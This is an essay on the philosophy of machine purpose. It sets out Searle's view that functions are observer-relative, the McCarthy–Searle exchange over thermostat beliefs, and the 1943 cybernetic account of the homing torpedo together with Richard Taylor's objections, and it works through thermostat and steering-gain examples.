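# Observer-relative and intrinsic purposes in designed machines

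## What it means to say that a machine has a purpose

Philosophers disagree about whether a designed machine can have a purpose of its own. Some argue that every purpose a machine has belongs to the people who design, use or describe it. Others argue that some machines have purposes regardless of what anyone thinks of them, because of how they regulate themselves, how they came to exist, what they have learned or what they need to keep going. The dispute arises in the philosophy of mind, biology and technology, and much of it depends on words that sound alike.

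A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, turns the heating on when the reading drops below a set value, and turns it off when the room has warmed up. It is natural to say that the designer wanted the room warm, that the device is for keeping the room warm, and that the device wants the room warm.

The sentence about the designer describes an intention, a state of a person's mind, and could be true even if the factory never built the device. Saying that the device is for keeping the room warm gives its function. The function of a thing or part is what it is for, as opposed to everything else it does, such as the thermostat's clicking, drawing a little current and covering a patch of wallpaper.

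"The device wants the room warm" is harder to interpret. Literally, it ascribes a desire to the device. More cautiously, it ascribes a goal, meaning a state that the device's behaviour tends to reach or keep despite disturbance. If someone opens a window, for example, the heating runs for longer. Such behaviour is goal-directed, and an onlooker can detect it without knowing who built the device or why. A thing can have a function without behaving in this way. A blanket is for keeping someone warm, but it doesn't adjust to a cold night. A thermostat with a snapped wire still has its function, since otherwise it would make no sense to call it broken, but its behaviour no longer tends towards any temperature. Part of the dispute among philosophers is whether goal-directed behaviour is enough for having a goal in some fuller sense.

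John Searle, an American philosopher of language, mind and society, was the best-known defender of the view that machines get their purposes from us. He taught at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1959 and died on 17 September 2025 at 93, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Obituary*. Outside philosophy he was famous for the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, without understanding them. Semafor's *‘Chinese room’ philosopher John Searle dies* (2025) adds that Berkeley removed his emeritus status in 2019 over sexual harassment allegations.

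### Intrinsic and observer-relative features

Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, uses a screwdriver to distinguish intrinsic features from observer-relative ones. The object's mass and its chemical composition, part wood and part metal, are intrinsic, meaning that it has them whatever anyone thinks about it. It is also a screwdriver, but only because people use it as one, made it to be one or regard it as one. Being a screwdriver is therefore observer-relative, meaning that the feature exists only because of the attitudes of designers, users or onlookers. Being money is also observer-relative, as is being a paperweight when the object is a stone.

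"Observer" here includes makers, owners, buyers and sellers. Observers need not be human, since in a later article Searle counts beaver dams and birds' nests among the cases in which animals impose functions on objects.

As a rough test of whether a feature is intrinsic, Searle suggests asking whether it could exist if there had never been any sentient beings. He adds that attitudes are themselves part of the world, so although being a screwdriver is observer-relative, a carpenter's regarding something as a screwdriver is an intrinsic fact about the carpenter. Mental states therefore count as intrinsic even though they would be missing from a world without minds. Artifacts raise a further problem that Searle does not address. If there had never been any people, the screwdriver would not exist and neither would its mass, yet mass is his model of an intrinsic feature. The test gives sensible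 results only if we hold the object fixed and ask which of its features depend on what anyone thinks of it.

Searle distinguishes two senses of "objective" to show that "observer-relative" does not mean "a matter of opinion". The epistemic sense applies to judgments. The claim that Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam in 1632 is epistemically objective because its truth does not depend on how anyone feels about it, whereas the claim that he was a better artist than Rubens is subjective. The ontological sense applies to how things exist. A mountain is ontologically objective because it exists whether or not anyone perceives it, while a pain is ontologically subjective because it exists only if somebody feels it.

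A claim can be objective or subjective regardless of whether the thing it describes exists objectively or subjectively. "Mount Everest is more beautiful than Mount Whitney" is a subjective judgment about things that exist objectively, while "I now have a pain in my lower back" is an objectively true or false claim about something that exists only for a subject. The claim that something is a screwdriver resembles the claim about pain. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions*, points out that Searle can therefore accept that there is a right answer to whether something is really a screwdriver, despite holding that people assign the function. Similarly, a heating engineer who says that a thermostat is for controlling the boiler and that this one is faulty may be right or wrong, even if the thermostat is for something only because of us.

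A pain depends on the subject who has it, while an object's being a screwdriver depends on someone else's attitudes, so Searle counts pains, like all mental states, as intrinsic. If a machine had a desire, that desire would also exist only for a subject, but the subject would be the machine itself, so the desire would not be relative to any observer.

Searle holds that all functions are observer-relative, including the heart's function of pumping blood. He acknowledges that many biologists and philosophers of biology disagree.

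### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

To want the room warm, in the full sense of "want", is to be in a state that is about the room being warm. Philosophers call this property of being about or directed at something "intentionality", and beliefs, desires and sentences all have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives as examples a desire for a piece of chocolate and thoughts about the real Manhattan or the fictional Harry Potter. The thing thought about need not exist, as with Harry Potter. Despite its name, intentionality has no special connection to intending. A fear of snakes has it, and so does an intention to go to the cinema.

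Searle separates three kinds of case with three remarks about thirst, which Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, sets side by side. A man who has drunk nothing all day says that he is thirsty. If he is telling the truth, he has a desire for water, and the desire does not get its aboutness from anyone else's state of mind. This is original intentionality. (Searle's own word for it is "intrinsic", but that word already has enough to do.)

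The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means that the speaker is very thirsty. It really is about thirst, but only because French speakers use those sounds and marks that way. Its intentionality is therefore derived, meaning that it comes from the intentions of users or makers.

When a gardener says that his lawn is thirsty, he is describing a dry lawn's capacity to absorb water, and nobody supposes that the lawn has a desire. Searle calls this as-if intentionality. The name can mislead, because as-if intentionality is only a way of talking and not a kind of intentionality. The lawn has no meaning at all, unlike the French sentence, which has a meaning that a foreigner can get wrong.

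Derived intentionality is a special case of function. When Searle diagrams a football play, he lets certain circles stand for the quarterback and the linemen, which gives the circles the function of representing those players. A screwdriver, however, has a function without representing anything. A machine might therefore have a function but no intentionality, or it might have the function of indicating something, as a fuel gauge indicates the fuel level.

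Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argues that we find it natural to describe our tools in mental terms because they are extensions of our purposes. We say that an automatic door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell, but nothing about the door follows from our saying so. He makes the same argument about thermostats. However, he thinks an artificial machine could think if it duplicated the relevant causal powers of the brain, and that whether something made of quite different materials could have those powers is an empirical question. He denies that running a program could be enough by itself.

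Searle also argued that we need the category of as-if intentionality. Everything in the universe follows the laws of nature with some regularity, so we can describe anything as if it were trying to carry out a project. He thought that anyone who refuses to separate such descriptions from real intentionality will end up with a universe in which everything is mental. His target was the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who rejects the division between original and derived intentionality. Jafarov agrees with Searle about the division but finds this argument unfair, because Dennett can exclude a lectern. Physics already explains why the lectern stays where it is, and attributing beliefs and desires to it would add nothing.

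### Two strengths of "intrinsic"

The claim that a machine has an intrinsic purpose can take a weaker or a stronger form, and arguments for the weaker form do not establish the stronger one.

The weaker claim is that the purpose is independent of observers, meaning that the thing has it whatever designers, users and onlookers think. "Intrinsic purpose" is the usual term, and a good one to reserve for this sense. Such a purpose may still depend on the thing's history or surroundings. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, warns that "intrinsic" in this debate has a different meaning from "intrinsic" in "intrinsic property", which some philosophers use for properties that are causally independent of outside forces.

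The stronger claim is that the purpose matters to the system itself, so that the system has something to gain or lose. The philosopher Hans Jonas meant this when he distinguished having a purpose from serving one. We can call it the system's "own purpose".

Suppose that hearts are for pumping blood because of how they evolved, and that this would be true even if nobody had ever thought about them. A heart would then have an intrinsic purpose, but it would not follow that pumping matters to the heart. Finding water, by contrast, does seem to matter to a thirsty dog looking for it.

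Nahas traces the contrast between external and internal purposes to Aristotle and Kant. A knife gets its purpose from its maker or user, whereas an organism appears to direct itself towards its own growth, survival and reproduction. Aristotle held that living things do this by nature, because they have souls, though Nahas notes that scholars dispute this reading of him. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant observed that organisms and artifacts both show an intricate order that we associate with skilled design and that matter would be very unlikely to produce on its own. But organisms also grow, repair themselves and reproduce, which no artifact of his time could do. Kant explained this difference by saying that an organism organizes itself, so that each part is both a means and an end for the others.

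In this older contrast, the weaker and stronger senses of "intrinsic" tend to apply together, because the ends that an organism does not get from outside are also ends in which it has a stake. Aristotle and Kant draw the boundary between living things and artifacts, whereas Searle draws it between minds and everything else, so for him the purpose of a heart is as observer-relative as the purpose of a knife.

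### Four questions to put to any machine

Philosophers have argued over thermostats, torpedoes, screwdrivers, coin-checking devices, robots, digital organisms and trained networks, and have compared them with a natural case, the heart. We can compare these cases by asking four questions about each.

1. Where did the purpose come from? A designer's plan, a user's habit, natural selection, training and a system's need to maintain itself are all candidates. An origin in someone else's plan does not settle everything. Parents may have a child so that somebody will inherit the farm, and the child will still have purposes of her own.

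2. Would the purpose outlast its observers? Imagine that everyone who made, uses or knows about the device disappears while the device goes on running. Is it still for anything? A purpose that began with a designer's intention might survive the designer, or it might lapse as soon as nobody has a use for the thing, so the answer to the question about origins does not give the answer here.

3. What makes failure a failure? Searle observes that a safety valve is for preventing explosions even if the manufacturer made it so badly that it prevents none. Physics describes the jammed valve and the working one equally well, and nothing in the description marks either as defective. Anyone who says that a machine has a purpose therefore has to say where the standard comes from. It might lie in the expectations of users, in the designer's specification, in what the thing's ancestors did, or in harm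 to the system.

4. Is anything at stake for the system? When the heating fails, the people in the room are cold, and that matters to them. This last question is about own purposes: whether the failure could also matter to the machine.

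## The thermostat: Searle's claim that its goal is ours

Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on when the room cools to 19.5 °C and off when it warms to 20.5 °C. The thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts when heated, so the strip bends as the temperature changes, which opens and closes an electrical contact.

It is 5 °C outside. At around 20 °C the room loses about 3 °C an hour, and the heater adds 6 °C an hour when it is on. The room therefore takes about 20 minutes to warm from 19.5 °C to 20.5 °C and another 20 to cool back, so the heater runs half the time. If someone leaves the window ajar and the loss rises to 4.5 °C an hour, each warming takes 40 minutes and each cooling about 13. The heater now runs three-quarters of the time, but the room still stays around 20 °C. With the window wide open, the heater can't keep up and the room cools towards 17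 °C. Once someone shuts the window, the room returns to 20 °C in just under an hour.

All of this is true whatever anyone thinks, but philosophers dispute whether 20 °C is the thermostat's goal. The only temperatures built into the device are the two at which it switches, and we get 20 °C by taking the midpoint.

Suppose the strip is part of a switch with two outlets, one live when the room is cold and the other when it is hot. Connecting the heater to the cold outlet gives the arrangement above. If an electrician instead connects a bell to the hot outlet and turns the dial up to 60 °C, the same switch works as a fire alarm. The strip bends and switches as before, but the bell does not affect the temperature, so the device no longer regulates anything. If the electrician connects the heater to the hot outlet and leaves the dial at 20 °C, the device heats a hot room. A room at 21 °C warms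 towards 35 °C, and a room at 19 °C gets no heat and cools towards 5 °C.

The tendency towards 20 °C belongs to the loop that the switch, the heater and the room form together, not to the part alone, since the part is the same in all three cases. People can destroy the tendency by rewiring the loop, but not by changing their minds about it. Whether the backwards wiring is a mistake, though, depends on what the person who did it intended. An apprentice who mixed up the outlets has made an error, but a lecturer who wanted to show students a runaway process has wired the same circuit correctly.

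### Searle and McCarthy on the thermostat's beliefs

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in 1979 that even machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle took up the remark in his 1980 article on the Chinese room, which argued against "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. He asked supporters of strong AI to consider seriously whether "the hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the same sense as our spouses and children do. Its beliefs would need content and conditions under which they were true, and they could be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious.

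Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints Searle's story of asking McCarthy which beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy answered that it had three: that the room was too hot, too cold, or just right. In our example, no position of the thermostat's switch corresponds to "just right", because at 20 °C the heater is on if the room is warming and off if it is cooling.

In 1980 Searle responded to McCarthy by asserting, "without argument", that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory of mind that implies otherwise is false. He added that a science of the mind should explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers, which it could not do if thermostats had minds too. One critic objected that science might overturn his assertion, as it had overturned the common-sense view that tables are solid. Searle replied that physicists had discovered something new about tables,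 whereas we already know the relevant facts about thermostats. He said that to show a thermostat had beliefs like ours, we would have to find, for example, that by some miracle it had a nervous system capable of supporting them.

A fuller case emerges if we combine these remarks with what Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), says about as-if intentionality:

1. If the thermostat wanted the room to be at 20 °C, the desire would be a real state of the thermostat, whatever anyone said about it.
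2. We can explain everything the thermostat does by the expansion of metal and the flow of current, without assuming any desire.
3. We can also explain why people talk as if it had one. They built it to do a job that they would otherwise do themselves, by noticing the cold and deciding to turn on the heater.
4. The talk is therefore either a metaphor or a report of what people want from the device, and we have no reason to think that the device wants anything.

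The second step looks too strong, because a complete neuroscience might also explain everything a person does without mentioning desires. Searle answers that our own thirst isn't a hypothesis we adopt to explain our behaviour. With dogs, we rely partly on their behaviour and partly on their having eyes, skin and so on that resemble ours, and we assume that similar causes have similar effects. A thermostat has nothing that resembles the causes of thirst in us. The argument therefore depends on evidence, as Searle accepts. He is confident that his table, computer and fountain pen are unconscious, but says that no one can prove it.

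Replacing the metal strip with a programmed chip would not change Searle's verdict. He holds that a physical system has syntax, the formal structure on which a program operates, only relative to an observer. Endicott (2020) examines this view in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*.

McCarthy (1980) thought that Searle had misunderstood him. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, he denied that all machinery, including telephones, light switches and calculators, has beliefs. He wrote that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only when it is the best way to express what someone knows about the system, and that the beliefs must satisfy certain axioms. Thermostats sometimes qualify. If we tell a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child can see why the furnace goes off without knowing anything about metal strips.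 McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. We wouldn't need numbers if no set had more than one member, but a number system should still include these simple cases.

McCarthy's test depends on what "someone" knows and how best to express it. On his account, a thermostat's beliefs therefore seem to be relative to an observer, and Searle could accept them as "as-if" beliefs. They disagree mainly about people. In later notes on Searle, McCarthy (1986) describes our ordinary mental notions in general as structure we ascribe from behaviour, without having to know about neurons. Searle thinks this confuses how we find out about other people's mental states with what those states are. Someone who is thirsty wants water even if nobody ever ascribes that desire to them.

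McCarthy's candle raises a problem for inferring the thermostat's goal from its behaviour. While the candle burns, the strip stays hot, the heater stays off and the room gets cold. The device has failed if its goal was a warm room, but not if its goal concerned the temperature of the strip. Going by behaviour alone, we should say that the goal concerned the strip, but people buy thermostats to control the temperature of rooms, so the description that mentions the room seems to come from us.

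Searle has a general account of why behaviour leaves this sort of question open. Beliefs and desires represent things under some aspects and not others, which he calls their "aspectual shape". A man who knows no chemistry may want water without wanting H₂O, even though anything he does to get water also gets him H₂O. The strip's temperature and curvature likewise rise and fall together, so nothing the thermostat does could show that it was aiming at one rather than the other. The man thinks of what he wants as water, but Searle would say that the thermostat has no such thought to settle which one it is aiming at.

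McCarthy's 1986 notes contain the beginnings of a reply. He argues that we can't interpret a complex system however we like, and compares the problem to breaking a code. A simple substitution cipher in an alphabetic language has only one solution once the message reaches about 20 letters, and we can confirm that solution by using it to decode further messages. Similarly, a machine with rich enough behaviour might have only one sensible interpretation. But a thermostat produces a single on-off signal, which is more like a coded message one letter long, so this reply does little to limit how we can interpret it.

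Even so, Searle doesn't object to talking about thermostats in mental terms. He says his own thermostat perceives changes in temperature, and he expects such metaphors to become new literal meanings eventually. "Goal" may already have acquired such a meaning among engineers. If so, the thermostat literally has the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C, in a sense that doesn't imply a mind. Searle's arguments about beliefs and desires don't count against goals in this thinner sense. To show that even these goals are ours, he would have to rely on his wider view that a function is always a cause plus a value that somebody assigns.

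### Water running downhill

Searle warns that if we take as-if descriptions literally, everything becomes mental. One of his examples is water running downhill. We can describe the water as trying to reach the bottom, ingeniously seeking the line of least resistance, and calculating the size of the rocks and the angle of the slope. We can also describe a falling stone as wanting to reach the centre of the earth and following the rule *s* = ½*gt*², where *s* is the distance fallen, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time. If such descriptions were enough to give a thermostat a mind, they would give one to the water and the stone too.

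The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that a thing has a mind whenever we can describe it in mental terms. It is less clear whether the argument also refutes the more modest claim that the thermostat has a goal. If a goal is a state that a thing tends to reach despite disturbance, then water has one too, since a stream flows around a fallen boulder and still reaches the bottom of the slope.

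Someone who wants to include the thermostat and exclude the stream therefore needs a stricter definition, which could require negative feedback. This is the engineering term for a process in which the gap between the actual and the target state drives a correction that shrinks the gap. When the room gets too cold, the cold bends the thermostat's strip and turns on the heater, which warms the room. No part of a stream responds to how far the water still has to fall, and water that runs into a hollow halfway down stays there. A stream also has no equivalent of the thermostat's dial, which can be turned to 18 °C to make the same parts settle around a different temperature.

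Another of Searle's examples, the gut, would probably still have goals under this stricter definition, because it regulates itself through feedback. Searle quotes an article from the journal *Pharmacology* that calls the gut "a highly intelligent organ" because it senses the quantity and chemical composition of the food inside it and adjusts its contractions to suit. He doubts that anyone could seriously treat the gut's "decision making" as the same kind of thing as a brain's. But attributing goals to the gut is a problem only if having a goal implies having a mind. Someone who uses "goal" without that implication can accept that guts and thermostats both have goals and still agree with Searle that neither wants anything.

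### A thermostat with nobody left

Searle explained our habit of ascribing beliefs to thermostats by saying that we designed them to serve our purposes. This is a claim about where the purpose came from, and it is easy to confuse with two stronger ones. The three claims are:

- The purpose originated in someone's intention.
- The purpose persists only while someone keeps the intention.
- The purpose consists in people's regarding the device as having it.

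To see how they differ, imagine that everyone on earth disappears one night in January. In one house, a battery charged by solar panels still powers an electric heater, and the thermostat keeps an empty bedroom at about 20 °C. In March a branch breaks the window, and the heater runs longer.

The claim about origins is still true in March. The disappearance didn't change the fact that an engineer designed the thermostat to control heaters and a householder set the dial. But these facts don't establish whether the thermostat is still for anything. A hedge that exists because somebody planted it can go on existing without the gardener.

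If the claim about persistence is true, the thermostat stopped being for anything on that January night, although nothing in the house changed. Gouvea (2021), in *On collectively assigning features to artifacts*, defends a view of this kind. He argues that many artifacts keep their functions partly because a group of people continues to treat them as having those functions. These attitudes can be unconscious or inactive, so on his view a thermostat can keep its function while everyone is asleep. He allows for exceptions, such as a new kind of tool that only its inventor knows about. As part of his evidence, he notes that some churches have become bookshops and concert venues, which shows that a thing's function can change long after it was built. However, the churches acquired new functions because people had new intentions for them, so they don't show that an old function lapses when nobody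 has any intentions at all.

The claim that the thermostat's purpose consists in how people regard it also implies that the purpose ended in January. Searle's own formula for the screwdriver is broader, since it also counts people using a thing or having made it for a job. Nobody is using the thermostat or regarding it as anything, but somebody made it to control a heater. If that is enough, the thermostat is still for heating the empty bedroom. Its purpose would still be observer-relative, because it would consist in what people once intended, so a purpose can outlast every observer without being intrinsic.

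Searle's remark about design supports only the claim that the thermostat's purpose came from its designers. It does not show that the purpose depends only on our attitudes, since a purpose might begin with a designer and later depend on something else, such as what the device does. Searle needs his general theory of functions to rule out that possibility.

### Miller's objection

In *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* (2005), the philosopher Seumas Miller argues that Searle's claim that artifacts are observer-relative is "either false or trivial", depending on which attitudes Searle has in mind.

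If he means the beliefs of people looking on, the claim is false. Believing that something is an artifact of a certain kind isn't enough to make it one. If members of a hippie community on drugs see an ice-cream cone as a screwdriver, it is still an ice-cream cone. Miller argues that such beliefs aren't necessary either. Suppose Robinson Crusoe designs and builds a tool for opening coconuts but is so pessimistic that he believes it can't work. Man Friday finds the tool and opens coconuts with it, but he has taken hallucinogenic drugs and believes he never succeeds. According to Miller, Crusoe has designed the tool for opening coconuts and Friday uses it for that, although nobody believes it is a coconut opener.

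If Searle instead means the intentions of people who make and use artifacts, Miller agrees that artifacts depend on them. But Miller thinks that in that case we learn from the term "observer-relative" only that intentions are subjective states, which nobody doubted.

Searle's best answer is to accept that he means intentions. His use of "observer" always covered makers and users, and in later work, as Gouvea reports, he called functions "intentionality-relative", which doesn't suggest a passive onlooker. Crusoe made the tool for opening coconuts and Friday uses it for that, so it meets Searle's condition whatever they believe about the results. The ice-cream cone is no problem either. Kroes reads Searle as treating attitudes as necessary but not sufficient for something to be a screwdriver, and Searle himself says that a real screwdriver's physical features enable it to do the job.

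The claim is also not trivial when understood this way. Suppose some scrap metal in an abandoned shed falls against a heater's wiring and happens to keep the shed at 20 °C. On Searle's view, the scrap isn't for anything until somebody finds it and decides to use it. A philosopher who thought that regulating a temperature was enough for having a purpose would have a real disagreement with him.

To give this answer, Searle would have to withdraw a claim about things like screwdrivers. Kroes quotes him as writing that "part of satisfying a description is being thought to satisfy that description", and Crusoe's coconut opener is a counterexample. If Searle withdraws the claim, only the people who make, install or use the thermostat can contribute to its purpose. A neighbour who remarks that it is for controlling the heating, or that it wants the room warm, contributes nothing to that purpose.

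### The four questions

At least two people gave our thermostat its purpose. An engineer designed it to control heaters, and a householder set its dial to 20 °C.

The thermostat would keep regulating the room after both of them were gone, for as long as the power lasted. Whether it would still be *for* keeping the room warm depends on whether a past intention is enough. Searle's formula seems to allow this, but a view that requires continuing attitudes does not.

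Suppose a landlord has locked the thermostat at 16 °C and the tenant wants the room at 20 °C. If the thermostat holds the room at 16 °C, it is working properly for the landlord but isn't doing what the tenant wants. We couldn't settle which of them is right by measuring the circuit. If the contact welded shut and the room climbed to 35 °C, they would agree that the thermostat had failed, but they would still be judging it by what they wanted from it.

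Nothing is at stake for the thermostat itself. Its metal strip would last as well at 10 °C as at 20 °C, and the heat it controls does not keep it in repair. If the heating fails, only the tenant is worse off.

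## The homing torpedo: the cyberneticians' claim and Richard Taylor's objections

A homing torpedo detects the sound of a ship's propellers with underwater microphones and steers towards whichever side is louder. If the ship changes course, so does the torpedo. It works by negative feedback, as a thermostat does, but it is easier to believe that the torpedo has a goal because it chases something.

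In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow gave a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as an example of a machine that is "intrinsically purposeful". Rosenblueth was a physiologist at Harvard, Wiener was a mathematician at MIT, and Bigelow had worked with Wiener on anti-aircraft fire. Their article became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Their claim contradicts Searle's view that a machine's goals are only ours.

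### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues looked at objects from the outside. An input, in their terms, is any outside event that changes the object, and an output is any change that the object produces in its surroundings. They ignored what happens in between, which let them describe animals and machines in the same way despite the differences in what they are made of. They then narrowed down the kinds of behaviour in five steps:

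1. Behaviour is any change in an object in relation to its surroundings. A thrown stone behaves, and so does a torpedo.
2. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for what it does. The stone's behaviour is passive because the energy came from the thrower. A torpedo has its own motor, so its behaviour is active.
3. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". Otherwise it is random.
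4. Purposeful behaviour has feedback if signals from the goal modify it along the way. A snake's strike at a frog probably has none, because it is over before a signal could travel from the snake's eyes to its muscles. The authors reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour with feedback.
5. Feedback behaviour is predictive if it allows for where the goal is going. An amoeba just follows whatever it is reacting to, but a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is about to be.

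A torpedo that steers straight at the ship's sound uses feedback but doesn't predict. One that steers ahead of the ship, like the cat, also predicts where the ship will be.

The third step matters most for our question. The authors define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a "definite correlation", in time or space, with another object or event. For the torpedo, this would be contact with the ship's hull. They admit that their definition of purposeful behaviour is vague, but they think we need the concept because we know it from our own voluntary acts. Someone who lifts a glass of water to her mouth chooses to do that, but not which muscles will contract or in what order. The authors call the purpose of such an act a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation.

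Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow deny that all machines are purposeful. People design roulette wheels so that the result will serve no purpose. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's hands go round without heading for any particular final condition. People use guns for definite purposes, but a gun works just as well when fired at random. A homing torpedo differs because the position of the target ship affects its behavior throughout its run.

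"Intrinsically purposeful" therefore describes how a machine performs rather than what its designers and users want from it. Such a machine has an intrinsic purpose in the weaker sense only if there is a fact, independent of what anyone thinks, about which final condition its performance is directed to.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow also say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems to exclude the snake. Nahas suggests that they used "feedback" in two senses: a signal from the goal that sets off the behaviour, which all purposeful behaviour needs, and further signals that keep correcting it, which only teleological behaviour needs.

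### The steering arithmetic

Suppose a torpedo is pointing 10° to one side of a distant ship, so that its heading error, *e*, is 10°. The torpedo measures the error, turns towards the ship through an angle of *k* × *e*, and then measures again. If the ship's direction hardly changes in the meantime, the new error is *e* − *ke*, or (1 − *k*)*e*. A negative error means that the torpedo is now pointing to the other side of the ship.

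| | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 2.5 | *k* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10° | 10° | 10° |
| After one turn | 5° | −15° | 15° |
| After two turns | 2.5° | 22.5° | 22.5° |
| After three turns | 1.25° | −33.75° | 33.75° |

With *k* = 0.5, each turn halves the error and the torpedo closes in. With *k* = 1, it points straight at the ship after one turn. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots, but by less each time. At exactly 2, it swings indefinitely between 10° on one side and 10° on the other. With *k* = 2.5, it swings more and more widely and misses.

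Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, and oscillates more and more widely. They compare this behavior to the tremor of a patient with a damaged cerebellum. They say that the machine "will miss the goal", which is a natural description, but it is hard to find anything in their definition that makes the run a failure.

If the goal is whatever final condition the torpedo in fact reaches, the torpedo can't fail. Even if it misses its target, runs out of fuel and sinks, it ends up in a definite correlation with a patch of seabed, which would then count as its goal.

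Perhaps, then, the goal is the condition that the behaviour is directed to, whether or not the torpedo reaches it. This sounds better, because the torpedo with *k* = 2.5 does turn towards the ship every time, but too far. However, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says that poorly damped feedback becomes positive instead of negative at certain frequencies of oscillation. If all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, a torpedo whose swings keep growing isn't behaving purposefully, so it has no goal to miss.

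The growing error doesn't settle the matter either. The last column of the table shows a device that turns away from the sound by half the error each time. Its errors are as large as those of the torpedo with *k* = 2.5, but if somebody built it to get away from ships, it is working well. The swinging torpedo, by contrast, always turns towards the ship, but this doesn't show what it is aiming at, because engineers might build a test vehicle to reproduce the same fault, and it would follow the same path without being defective.

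The torpedo would hit the ship if we turned *k* down to 1.25, since its errors would then run 10°, −2.5°, 0.625°, but that is how a different torpedo would behave. We need some reason to treat the adjusted torpedo as the standard for the original one. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives a reason when it introduces its light-chasing machine as designed "with the purpose of" hitting the light. The standard therefore comes from the designer, although the definition was supposed to work without referring to a designer.

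### Taylor's objections

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, criticized the article's ideas after Wiener's book *Cybernetics* had made them famous. In 1950, *Philosophy of Science* published his criticism, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and his rejoinder in a single issue.

Part of Taylor's complaint was that the definitions cover too much. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950), he notes that a perfectly still object "behaves" if the things around it are moving. By this definition, a lighthouse behaves whenever a ship goes past. He also notes that the cyberneticians use the word "correlation" only once and don't define it. In its ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, and everything that comes to rest stands in some relationship to something.

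Suppose a clock breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve. Its hands have reached a final condition that is correlated in time with another event, the start of the year, but nobody would conclude that the clock had been aiming at this. A roulette wheel that a dishonest casino has weighted to stop always at the same number is a harder case, because it reaches a definite final position from almost any spin.

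In *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian article on the cybernetic concept of an "internal goal", Rózsahegyi (1969) defends the 1943 definition's treatment of clocks. She argues that if a wall clock stopped at eleven, that position was not its goal, because it doesn't help us understand how the clock ran beforehand. Her argument seems right about the clock, but it doesn't help with the roulette wheel, because the weight explains both how the wheel slows down and where it stops.

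The original classification could exclude the weighted roulette wheel, because only active behaviour counted as purposeful and the wheel gets its energy from the croupier. But as Nahas points out, Rosenblueth and Wiener dropped this requirement in their reply and allowed passive behaviour to be purposeful, such as the movement of a compass or the weighted wheel. After that it is hard to see how they could exclude a stream, which gets round most obstacles and ends up in the sea.

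Taylor also objected to the words "may be interpreted". An interpretation needs an interpreter, so the phrase seems to bring in an observer where the cyberneticians needed a fact about the machine. He thought that we can't pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly relying on human purposes. When a torpedo hits a ship, it touches the hull, makes a loud noise, kills some fish and destroys itself. We probably choose the first of these results as the goal because we know what navies want.

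The phrase is less damaging than this suggests. A palaeontologist may interpret a piece of stone as a jawbone, and if she is right, it was a jawbone before she looked. Behaviour could be open to interpretation in the same way, with the purpose already there to discover. But something has to make one interpretation correct and the others wrong, and the 1943 article doesn't say what. The authors themselves call their definition "operationally largely meaningless", although they think the concept is useful.

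A further objection is that the goal may not exist. The 1943 definition requires another object or event with which the behaviour can become correlated, and feedback requires signals from it. Yet a tailor can hunt for a pin that isn't there, even though no pin sends him signals and he will never reach a final condition involving one.

An older theory explains this case better. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry started from a provisional definition: an action has a purpose if it is determined by its agreement with what the agent expects. The tailor crawls about because he expects to find the pin that way, and he can expect this even though there is no pin. Taylor knew Perry's article and thought that the thesis it reviewed was virtually the same as the cyberneticians', down to the examples of the thermostat and the steam-engine governor.

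The problem of the missing pin also arises for the torpedo. Suppose a submarine fires a homing torpedo by mistake into an empty stretch of sea, where it circles until its battery runs down. Until the moment of detection, a torpedo that finds a ship behaves in exactly the same way. The crew would say their torpedo was searching for a ship, but under the 1943 definition it had no goal, because there was no ship.

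### The reply and the rejoinder

Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their article. Their main answer was that if "purpose" is to have a place in science, we must be able to recognize a purpose from the act, without speculating about what is inside the thing that acts. We don't open up a cat to find out whether it is chasing a mouse. They thought that if a machine's behaviour has the same observable features, we should describe it in the same way.

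According to Rózsahegyi, the cyberneticians held that the goal of a sound-seeking torpedo is the source of the sound, the goal of a light-seeking machine is the light, and the goal of a mechanical dog that chases a rabbit is the rabbit. They said that a machine can also have the goal of avoiding light, and that what its designers wanted is irrelevant to what its goal is.

This view has much in its favour. Suppose some fishermen find an abandoned torpedo. They could play sounds to it from different directions and see which way the rudder moves. They might discover that it turns towards the noise of propellers but not towards whale sounds. They could then predict what it would do near a ship without knowing anything about its designer. We learn much more about a thing's goal by testing it under many conditions than by watching where it ends up.

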